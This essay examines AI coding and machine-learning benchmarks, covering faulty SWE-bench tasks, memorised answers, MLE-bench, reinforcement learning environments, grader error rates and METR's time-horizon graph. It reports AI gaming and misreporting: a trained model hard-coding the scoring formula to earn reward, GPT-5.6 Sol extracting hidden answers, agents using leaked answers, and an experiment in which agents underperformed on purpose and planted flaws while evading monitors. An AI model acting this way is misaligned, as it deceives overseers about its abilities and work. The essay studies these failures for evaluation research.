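In Latent Space's podcast interview *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, OpenAI researcher Olivia Watkins describes SWE-bench Verified as one of the field's "North Star" benchmarks for coding. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, says in the same interview that benchmarks become popular when they measure something important and models score about 20% or less, which leaves developers room to improve their models. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly cited their SWE-bench Verified scores to show progress, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

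By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the models or the test caused the slowdown. It selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description did not mention, such as the name of a new function. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems.

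The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult, and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score 83.6%, so the leading models were already close to the highest score they could get fairly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier been confident that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. Its page for the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

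OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the issue did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The model had evidently learned about the finished software during training.

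To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the task and its solution, and 15 turns to draw details out of each model, while another model judged how much new information came out. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini needed only a task's ID to reproduce both the problem and the corrected line of code.

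Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best score had risen six points in six months, so memorized answers could in principle account for the whole gain. OpenAI did not show that they did, and a model can sometimes guess a missing requirement without having seen the answer.

### SWE-bench Pro repeats the pattern

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, made by the data company Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, including tasks that would take a professional days to complete. Deng and Da kept part of the collection private to limit contamination. In OpenAI's probe, models showed far less memorisation of the new test, and none could reproduce a complete solution from memory.

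The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined them under a researcher's supervision, and five engineers reviewed each one separately. The agents found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249, so OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* puts the share of broken tasks at about 30%. Many had the same faults as before, and others had tests so incomplete that a partial fix could pass. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, less than five months after making it and in the same week that it released GPT-5.6 Sol.

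The top score of 80.3% is higher than a model could get by solving only the sound tasks. Even on the lower count of 200 broken tasks, only 531 were sound, and that score means solving 587. The best model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks. The same review blamed overly lenient tests for only about 30. In the other cases the model must have guessed what the tests required or remembered it, unless the reviewers were wrong to call the tasks broken.

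Watkins says it is much easier to find a fault by studying a strong agent's best attempt than by reading only the task. Faults in CORE-Bench likewise went unnoticed while agents scored around 20%. Developers therefore tend to discover how badly a test measures ability only after they have spent months improving their models on it. Stronger models can shorten this delay. OpenAI's second audit used them to inspect tasks at a scale that had previously been too expensive.

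### Passing tests and writing usable code

Even correct tests would leave out much of what programmers want. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR examined 15 of the attempts by hand and found none that could be merged without changes. The four that had passed all the tests still needed an estimated 26 minutes of work on average, mostly because they lacked adequate tests, documentation or formatting.

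For a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of those. After adjusting for this strictness, METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that pass the tests. METR does not regard this as a fixed limit on ability, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review.

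METR used these results to warn forecasters against reading benchmark scores too literally. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin and trains its own coding models, built a benchmark around the same question. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks and grading criteria for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. A solution gets zero if it fails any criterion that a maintainer would require it to meet before merging. A language model adjusts the tests to fit the names the agent chose, so that good work isn't rejected over a function's name.

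One task is to write a new function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, so the solution would have passed an ordinary test of the program's behaviour. It still failed here because a later change to the function would have affected only the first line.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and more criteria. The best model at its launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1. Cognition's own SWE-2 ranked third of eight models on the old version and sixth on the new one. SWE-2's drop is weak evidence that it was tuned too closely to its maker's test, because Kimi K3 lost slightly more points. Outsiders can do little to check the benchmark because Cognition keeps the tasks private. Epoch AI's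 *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the earlier version "Not enough info".

### How much of the progress was real

Most of the rise on SWE-bench probably reflects better programming. The 12 projects were already public in 2023, when Claude 2 solved only about 2% of the tasks. Jimenez and colleagues also found that most models did about as well on issues from 2023 as on older ones, which suggests that exposure to a project's later code did not help much at the time. Newer models may remember more, and the benchmark's popularity has spread its answers more widely. But Claude Opus 5.5 scores 45.5% on FrontierCode 2.0's private tasks, which are harder and have stricter grading. For 80% of these tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally adopted, so memorising the project's history would often not be enough.

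METR's maintainer reviews are of limited help on this point. The maintainers accepted a larger share of solutions from newer models than from older ones, though their acceptance rate rose more slowly than the test scores, perhaps by 9.6 percentage points a year. METR considers that difference weak evidence, and it is no longer statistically significant when the comparison includes only the best models of their time. More importantly, the maintainers were judging solutions to the same public tasks, so they would probably accept a good fix that a model had memorised.

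### Whether developers needed the repair

Developers were already making progress on the faulty version. By August 2024, just before the repair, the best agents had reached 20% on the full SWE-bench and 43% on the easier set. An impossible task lowers every model's score but doesn't change which model is ahead. If 31.7% of the original tasks were sound, as OpenAI's review implies, the full set contained about 727 usable tasks, more than the 500 in the repaired version. The original was therefore good enough to rank models, but its scores were about half what they should have been, which mattered for safety assessments.

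The repair did help developers in other ways. The smaller set cost less to run, and OpenAI and the benchmark's creators supplied new software that made the tests more reliable. Some faulty tasks were unfair but could still be passed by a lucky guess, which could make comparisons between models less reliable, or distort the rewards if developers trained on such tasks.

OpenAI could have gained most of these advantages without publishing anything, since it paid for the review itself. Publication mainly helped its competitors and independent developers, who could not easily have hired 93 programmers and had few alternatives in 2024. Watkins recalls the field lacked good tests of real-world coding when SWE-bench appeared, and Glaese says OpenAI and the industry learned a lot from the repaired version. That counts against the claim that leading companies learn almost nothing from public benchmarks.

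By 2026 companies with large coding businesses had better sources of information than SWE-bench Verified. Cognition says it learned from Devin that models struggle to infer what users want and to respect unwritten constraints. SWE-bench Verified could not have revealed either weakness, because it measured only whether a change passed the tests. Model makers also hear from customers like Cognition, whose head of research, Silas Alberti, has tested nearly every Claude model inside Devin, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026). Latent Space's host said people could feel the difference between successive versions of GPT-5 even though the benchmarks barely showed it.

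The repair therefore probably sped up coding agents somewhat in 2024 and 2025, mostly outside OpenAI, and mattered much less afterwards. Each point gained on FrontierCode may have a larger effect. METR warned in 2025 that repeatedly improving models on automatic scores might encourage cheating without making programmers more productive. A test that measures whether people can use the code avoids some of that wasted effort, and Cognition has offered FrontierCode to all model makers, hoping to push "the frontier even further".

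### The decision closest to the score

In early 2025, OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified both to sell o3-mini and to assess its risks. At the launch, OpenAI called o3-mini its best released model on the benchmark and reported scores of 39% with an open-source scaffold and 61% with internal tools meant to bring out the model's full ability. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* rated the model Medium for Model Autonomy, the first model to reach that level, because of its improved coding and research engineering. OpenAI had named SWE-bench as one of several tests for this level, so the score probably contributed to the rating.

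The rating did not prevent the release, because the framework allowed OpenAI to deploy models rated Medium. The model had also received Medium ratings for persuasion and for help with weapons of mass destruction, so its overall rating would have been Medium even if its autonomy rating had stayed Low. OpenAI's three posts about these benchmarks mention no safeguard or delay that resulted from a score.

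OpenAI had repaired the benchmark to help judge when a model reached Medium autonomy, but it stopped using that level about eight months later. In April 2025 it released o3 and o4-mini under a revised framework that tracked AI Self-improvement instead of Model Autonomy. The *o3 and o4-mini system card* places both models below the new category's High threshold.

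## When a test becomes a training signal: MLE-bench and reinforcement learning environments

OpenAI's Model Autonomy category covered machine-learning research as well as ordinary programming. If AI agents could do that research, they might improve AI faster than people could learn to make it safe. In October 2024 OpenAI published MLE-bench, a benchmark for the engineering side of machine-learning research, and other teams soon used it to build better research agents.

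### A test made from old competitions

Kaggle is a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset, and the best entrants win bronze, silver or gold medals. To build *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started with 5,673 finished competitions. They set aside the less carefully vetted ones, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. In one, entrants predict how mRNA vaccines degrade, and in another they detect ink in ancient scrolls.

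An agent gets a competition's description and data, and has 24 hours on a computer with one graphics processor (GPU) to train a model and submit the model's predictions. Kaggle often keeps its test answers secret, so in those cases Chan and colleagues made a new test set from part of the public training data. A program scores the predictions and works out where they would have placed in the original contest. The main result is the share of attempts that would have won a medal. In a contest with over 1,000 teams, winning a medal means finishing in the top 10%.

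The best agent in 2024 combined OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, a scaffold designed for Kaggle. It won medals in 16.9% of the competitions, or 34.1% when it had eight attempts at each. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of them with AIDE but only 0.8% with one general-purpose scaffold.

Chan and colleagues proposed MLE-bench as a measure for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and for similar policies at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They warned that agents able to improve their own training code could advance AI much faster than human researchers. They released the benchmark's code partly to make that risk more visible and partly to help people study what agents can do. They also supplied seven extra competitions for developing agents without practising on the test, so they expected the benchmark to guide development.

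### What other teams did with it

By August 2026, *ScienceFlow* (2026), which presents an agent for machine-learning engineering, could call MLE-bench the "de facto evaluation protocol" for such agents. OpenAI's *MLE-bench* page, which hosts the code and public leaderboard, shows how quickly scores rose. Two later papers report further results: *Beyond Solution-Centric Search* (2026), which introduces an agent called Iris, and *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), from Google and Johns Hopkins University.

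| Date | Agent | Medal rate on all 75 competitions | Time per competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE with o1-preview | 16.9% | 24 hours |
| May 2025 | Meta's AIRA-dojo | 31.6% | 24 hours |
| February 2026 | Disarray | 77.8%, using leaked answers | 24 hours |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve | 61.3% | 12 hours |
| August 2026 | Iris | 64.9% | 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Pro² Agent | 70.7% | 24 hours |
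| November 2026 | Pro² Agent | 76.0% | 48 hours |

Chen and colleagues call 76.0% the highest medal rate reported on the full benchmark, which is true only if one leaves out Disarray. OpenAI lists four competitions in which the files given to agents reveal the answers, and Disarray's makers acknowledge that it used leaked answers. Those four competitions account for at most 5.3 percentage points, so Disarray would still have scored about 72% without them, unless it also used leaks that OpenAI has not listed. OpenAI has postponed fixing the faults until a second version of the benchmark, because fixing them now would invalidate the results already on the leaderboard.

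Better language models explain some of the rise, but the teams also improved the software around the models. The clearest evidence comes from a Meta paper, *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), which compares AIRA-dojo with its successor, AIRA2, on a 30-competition subset of MLE-bench. Both systems used Gemini 3.0 Pro and had a 24-hour limit. AIRA-dojo won medals in 25.8% of its runs, while AIRA2 won medals in 41.1% with one GPU and 57.8% with eight.

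Much of AIRA2's advantage came from better evaluation during the agent's search for solutions. A research agent tries many solutions, scores each on data it has set aside, and builds on the best ones. In earlier systems the agent chose which data to set aside and reported its own scores, so a lucky choice or a bug in the scoring code could look like progress. Meta's researchers fixed the division of the data in advance. The agent trains on 80% of it, a separate program scores each solution on another 10%, and the last 10% is used only to choose the final submission. The agent never sees the answers for either 10% portion.

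Hambardzumyan and colleagues credit this procedure with raising the agent's average position on the human leaderboards by 13.0 percentile points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72. Without it, the agent stopped improving after the first day. Earlier researchers had blamed this kind of plateau on *overfitting*, in which a solution fits the data used to select it too closely and does worse on new data. Meta's experiment suggests that the main cause was noisy measurement. Research on evaluation methods routinely deals with consistent test data, hidden answers and independent grading, and here these practices produced a more capable agent. Pro² Agent also keeps its grading outside the agent's reach.

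The gains extended beyond Kaggle. AIRA2 beat the best published results on 6 of 20 research tasks in another benchmark, and Iris did better than two coding agents at improving scaffolds and at training language models. These are steps towards the automated AI research that Chan and colleagues wanted to watch for.

MLE-bench has had safety uses too. OpenAI used the 30-competition subset in GPT-5's system card. *ScienceFlow*'s survey of the field mentions an experiment in which researchers got machine-learning agents to underperform on purpose or plant hidden flaws in their solutions while evading AI monitors. Chan and colleagues believed that a model that could solve a large fraction of the benchmark could probably carry out many open-ended machine-learning tasks. Agents now win medals in most of the competitions, so by that standard they can probably do such tasks already. But the competitions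 come with clean data and an agreed measure of success, and real research often starts with neither, so a high score doesn't show how much of an AI company's research an agent could take over.

### From a score to a reward

Meta's agents used scores to choose between solutions without changing the underlying language model, whereas reinforcement learning uses scores to change the model. A *reinforcement learning environment* is a setting where a model attempts tasks, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a folder of code. Each task has instructions and a grader, whose scores serve as the rewards. Any benchmark with an automatic grader already has most of these parts.

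In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) turned 12 of MLE-bench's competitions into training environments. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on one competition at a time, using the benchmark's score as the reward for each valid submission. The best of the trained model's 128 attempts beat the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a scaffold but no extra training, by an average of 22%. The comparison shows how much practice on a test can raise the score on that test, but it doesn't show that the small model became a better engineer in general.

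The model did not always learn what the researchers wanted. In one competition, the task is to find the phrase in a tweet that best conveys its sentiment. The model wrote the scoring formula into its own program and used it to search the test tweets for a phrase, without doing any machine learning. To fix this, the researchers gave partial credit for steps such as loading the data or training a model. A separate copy of the original model inserted code into the program to print a message after each completed step. If the model in training had inserted this code itself, it could have earned credit by printing the messages without doing the work.

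Later teams used MLE-bench only for testing and trained on other tasks. *AceGRPO* (2026) started with a larger collection of competitions, removed the 68 that overlapped with MLE-bench, and trained on the remaining 134. *MLExpert* (2026) describes a similar exclusion. This precaution makes the scores more credible, which matters as much to developers checking whether their training works as it does to evaluators.

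### Wei and Yao on what evaluation is worth

In 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei gave a general reason to expect this kind of reuse. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily the result can be verified. Five properties make verification easy in this sense: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and the check can rank solutions by how good they are.

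Wei treats being able to verify solutions as equivalent to being able to create a reinforcement learning environment. Wei adds that doing some work in advance, such as writing an answer key or thorough tests for a program, can make a task easier to verify. Much research on evaluation methods consists of this kind of work. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, similarly says that verifiability is the feature that best predicts what AI will learn to do well (quoted in Willison, 2025).

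As evidence, Wei notes that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved them so far. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei also notes, hard-to-verify benchmarks tend not to become popular. A list of popular benchmarks will therefore contain few hard-to-verify tasks, whether or not AI can learn them. Yang and colleagues' experiment is better evidence, since the same model improved greatly once it had a grader to learn from. It also shows that training can work when feedback is slow. Checking a prediction file is quick, but producing one can mean training a model for hours, and Yang and colleagues had to change the training method so that it did not favour solutions just because they ran fast.

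Shunyu Yao, one of the creators of SWE-bench, reached a related conclusion in *The Second Half* (2025). Yao argued that researchers now had a general recipe for training AI on tasks as different as programming and creative writing. The scarce skill would be deciding what to train AI to do, so "evaluation becomes more important than training". Yao was mainly concerned with making AI useful. It had beaten people at chess and on difficult exams with little visible effect on the economy, which Yao blamed on tests that differ from real work in basic ways.

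Wei's argument implies that better verification makes AI easier to train, and Yao's implies that better choices of what to test make it more useful. Both give people worried about acceleration reason to think that evaluation research now contributes directly to capabilities. The same reasoning applies to safety problems that can be measured reliably, which is why automated research on alignment failures is possible.

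### What companies pay for

Companies' spending supports Wei and Yao's argument. In *'Reinforcement Learning Gym' Startup, Buoyed by Labs' Appetite For Training Data*, Palazzolo reports for The Information, a technology news outlet, that AI developers pay startups to copy popular applications such as Salesforce and Excel so that models can practise using them. One of these startups, the two-year-old Fleet, reached a valuation of $750 million. The Information also reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments over the following year, though a plan under discussion is weaker evidence than money spent.

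Chris Barber and JS Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and environment startups for Epoch AI. They report that a single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, and that a customer who wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much. An employee of one startup estimated that customers ask for environments for training 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarking. This is one seller's impression, but it suggests that much of the paid work on tasks and graders now goes into training.

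The interviews also show how much the two activities have in common. Buyers want tasks that a model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, because if every attempt fails, there is no success to reinforce and the task may be impossible. To prove that a task is possible, they can ask a second person to solve it without help. OpenAI's reviewers also searched SWE-bench for impossible tasks.

### What a grader's errors cost in training

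Repairing a grader can make the reward favour correct answers more strongly. Suppose a grader rejects a share *a* of correct answers and accepts a share *b* of wrong ones, and each accepted answer earns a reward of 1. A correct answer then earns 1 − *a* on average and a wrong one earns *b*, so the reward favours correct answers by 1 − *a* − *b*. If *a* = 0.30 and *b* = 0.05, this difference is 0.65. Repairing the grader so that it accepts every correct answer raises the difference to 0.95, an increase of almost half.

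A developer could offset a smaller gap by adjusting the model more after each attempt, but that would also amplify the random errors. The benefit of a better grader is therefore easier to see in the number of attempts needed. If the model solves half the tasks, each attempt scored by the repaired grader provides about twice as much information about what works, so the developer needs roughly half as many attempts.

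On hard tasks, accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting correct ones. Suppose the model is right in 50 of 1,000 attempts. The original grader rewards 35 correct answers and about 48 wrong ones, so more than half of the rewards go to failures. If it accepted every correct answer, it would reward all 50, but it would still reward about 48 wrong ones. If it instead kept rejecting 30% of correct answers but stopped accepting wrong ones, it would reward only the 35 correct answers, which is much better for training.

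The formula assumes that errors are random, but in practice they often follow a pattern. Some of SWE-bench Verified's tests rejected any solution that used the wrong name for a function, and a model trained on such tests would learn to guess names. A grader that always accepts a particular trick does more damage, because the trick becomes more common and *b* rises as the model trains.

### Seeing a two-point improvement

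Developers also need to know whether a change has helped, and they can't tell if the test is too small, even with a perfect grader. Suppose two models each solve about 80% of 500 independent tasks. The *standard error*, the typical size of the chance variation in a score, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) for each model, or 1.8 percentage points. For the difference between two independent scores, it is √2 times as large, about 2.5 points, so a two-point gain could easily be luck.

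If both models attempt the same 500 tasks, a paired analysis can often give a more precise comparison. Only the tasks that one model solves and the other fails help show which is better. If *d* is the share of tasks on which the models disagree and δ is the difference between their scores, the standard error of the difference is √((*d* − δ²)/500). Suppose the models disagree on 50 tasks, of which the new one wins 30 and loses 20. Its lead is two points with a standard error of 1.4, which is inconclusive. If they disagree on only 20 tasks and the new model wins 15, the lead is still two points, but the standard error falls to 0.9 and chance is an unlikely explanation. Pairing requires no extra test runs, and it helps most when a developer compares two similar versions of one model.

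Agent researchers still handle such uncertainty inconsistently. On Meta's 30 competitions, the best version of AIRA2 won medals in 72.2% of its 24-hour runs, with a standard error of 4.7 points, and its rival CobraAgent won medals in 78.9%, with a standard error of 1.1. The two standard errors seem to measure different things, so the smaller one doesn't necessarily mean CobraAgent's result is more precise. The 4.7 matches a calculation that treats all 90 of AIRA2's runs as independent, while the 1.1 matches the variation among three overall scores, which leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of competitions.

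The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. CobraAgent won more medals, but AIRA2 placed higher on the leaderboards on average, at the 81.5th percentile against CobraAgent's 72.7th. *MLE-World* (2026) reports a similar reversal among agents on 17 competitions, where a single run could change the gold medal rate by two points. In one of these competitions, 150 teams share a perfect score, so a submission that scored 0.99996 out of 1 won no medal.

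In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI studied how such problems affect language model development. Training a large model is so expensive that developers compare their options on small ones and trust that the winner will also be best at full size. The researchers call a benchmark's ability to separate better models from worse ones its signal, and the random variation in its scores during training its noise. They used 30 benchmarks and 375 open models, the largest about 500 times the size of the smallest.

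Benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio led to more reliable decisions from small experiments, and those with less noise better predicted how larger models would perform. Simply dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark made it more reliable, and averaging over several versions of a model saved during training also helped. A developer who adopts these remedies should choose the wrong option less often, without writing any new tests. According to the course behind the RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, developers base every training decision on benchmark numbers, from the mix of data to the version they release.

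This kind of precision helps developers more than it helps people making safety decisions. A developer makes many choices that each improve a score by a point or two, and the gains add up. People judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold rarely need to distinguish 80% from 82%. A bigger risk for them is a grader or scaffold that understates the true figure by 30 points. Error bars still protect them from false confidence, but techniques for picking the better of two nearly equal models mostly help developers build the next model.

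### Do better graders make models more honest?

Defenders of this research can reply that good graders also prevent reward hacking. A model that earns rewards for wrong answers learns to produce answers that merely look right, and it may keep doing so when it works for users. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said that making a grader resistant takes many rounds of checking.

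False rejections can encourage cheating too. If a task is so badly specified that the grader rejects every honest solution, then *a* = 1 and the reward gap is −*b*. Only attempts that trick the grader earn any reward, so training favours them. Removing such tasks should make a model more honest as well as more capable.

The safety benefit is probably real but incomplete, because a check removes only the cheating it can detect. If a developer cuts *b* from 0.05 to 0.01, further training will favour the tricks that remain. Companies also want this work done for commercial reasons, since a model that cheats on its training tasks wastes the money spent on them.

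### Would companies build these tools anyway?

Jennifer Li, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, told TechCrunch that the major AI companies already build environments themselves but also use outside suppliers because the work is so complex, Shafaq News reports. Barber and Denain heard that in-house work was growing, partly because companies want to keep their training priorities secret. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks. MLE-bench's 75 competitions would add almost nothing to a collection of that size, but they gave smaller teams a common target that few could have built themselves.

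A published method for finding faulty graders could matter more to a large company than a published benchmark, because it applies to every task the company owns. Mechanize, a startup that builds environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing power to train on each task. For 500,000 tasks that comes to $1.2 billion, and if a tenth of the tasks were useless, $120 million would be wasted. A company with that much at stake has a strong reason to develop its own method. But Barber and Denain's interviewees described quality control at scale as the main bottleneck, so companies' spending has not yet solved the problem, and outside research could still help.

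Meta's researchers developed AIRA2's evaluation procedure themselves and then published it, so the acceleration is easier to see among those who copy it than at Meta. Heineman and colleagues tested their remedies on open models, so their results can't show whether the leading companies were already using something similar privately. If they were, the paper mainly helped smaller developers catch up.

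## METR's time-horizon graph: who used it and for what

People mostly use METR's time-horizon graph to judge how fast AI is improving. Safety researchers, investors and campaigners for a slowdown have all drawn on it since METR first published it in March 2025. The graph gives developers less direct help than a benchmark like MLE-bench, because METR keeps some of the tasks private and its headline result is a single figure for each model. Developers can practise on a benchmark like MLE-bench, or use its scores to choose between solutions.

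### How METR calculates a time horizon

Most benchmarks are too hard for early models and too easy a few years later, so their scores can't show progress over a long period. METR instead measured a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used 170 tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to identify which of four files contains a script. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

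Professionals with about five years' experience made over 800 timed attempts at the tasks, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length, *t*, is the geometric mean time of its successful attempts. Nobody had been timed on 21 of the tasks, so the researchers estimated their lengths. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the results.

For each agent, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts its chance of success, *p*, from the length of the task:

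*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the agent's *50% time horizon*. *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 0.86, an agent with a horizon of 100 minutes succeeds on 80% of 20-minute tasks, 36% of 200-minute tasks and 12% of 1,000-minute tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore five times shorter than its 50% horizon, which is within the range of four to six times that Kwa and colleagues found for the models.

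The 50% chance is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's chance of solving any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always solved about a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

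The graph plots each model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR had announced a doubling time of around seven months in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). If the trend continued, AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

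The doubling time is more certain than any single model's horizon. If METR happened to choose tasks that are unusually easy for AI, all the horizons would be too long, but the doubling time would hardly change. Even if every horizon were ten times too long, AI would reach a given horizon only 3.3 doublings later than the trend suggests, which is just under two years at 207 days per doubling.

### What the figures can and cannot support

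Thomas Kwa, one of the lead authors, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that many people overstated the graph's precision. METR had put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa thought it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best. The horizon also doesn't measure how long an AI can work alone, since agents usually finish much faster than people. Nor does it show how long a job someone can safely delegate to an AI, since some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

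The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR found that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Within software, the horizon also depends on whose working time is measured. On a small set of METR's own programming issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a newcomer two hours might take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes.

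Nathan Witkin argued in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* that METR should have led with the finding that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the "messiest" half of the tasks. Kwa and colleagues had rated tasks for messiness, meaning features of real work such as a changing environment. The finding is a good reason not to read the horizon as a measure of ordinary work, but it is a weaker objection to the trend, because success rose at a similar pace on the messier and tidier tasks.

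But the trend depends on METR's choice of tasks. When METR expanded the collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the data without assuming that equal multiples of human time are equally hard for AI. They found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but a doubling in one part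 of the graph may represent much less progress than a doubling in another.

By June 2026 METR could no longer reliably measure the strongest models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding those attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks and gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

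It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The trend is weak support, because a dangerous model might depart from it. As METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, evaluations are meant to catch surprisingly capable models.

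In November 2026 METR published results from longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, sums up METR's position. On one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

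### Forecasts, risk assessments and politics

The graph has changed what some forecasters believe. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within two months, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) did not take the estimate literally but concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative.

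METR's data can also make people expect slower progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen reasonable arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) noted that horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, faster than before but without a very large jump.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, also uses time horizons to forecast when AI will automate programming. Its timelines model needs an assumption about how much the growth in horizons will accelerate, and Kwa points out that there is little data on this. Changing that assumption alone can move the forecast arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such forecasts with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally.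 At 80% success, one extrapolation from METR's data, not made by METR itself, gave horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

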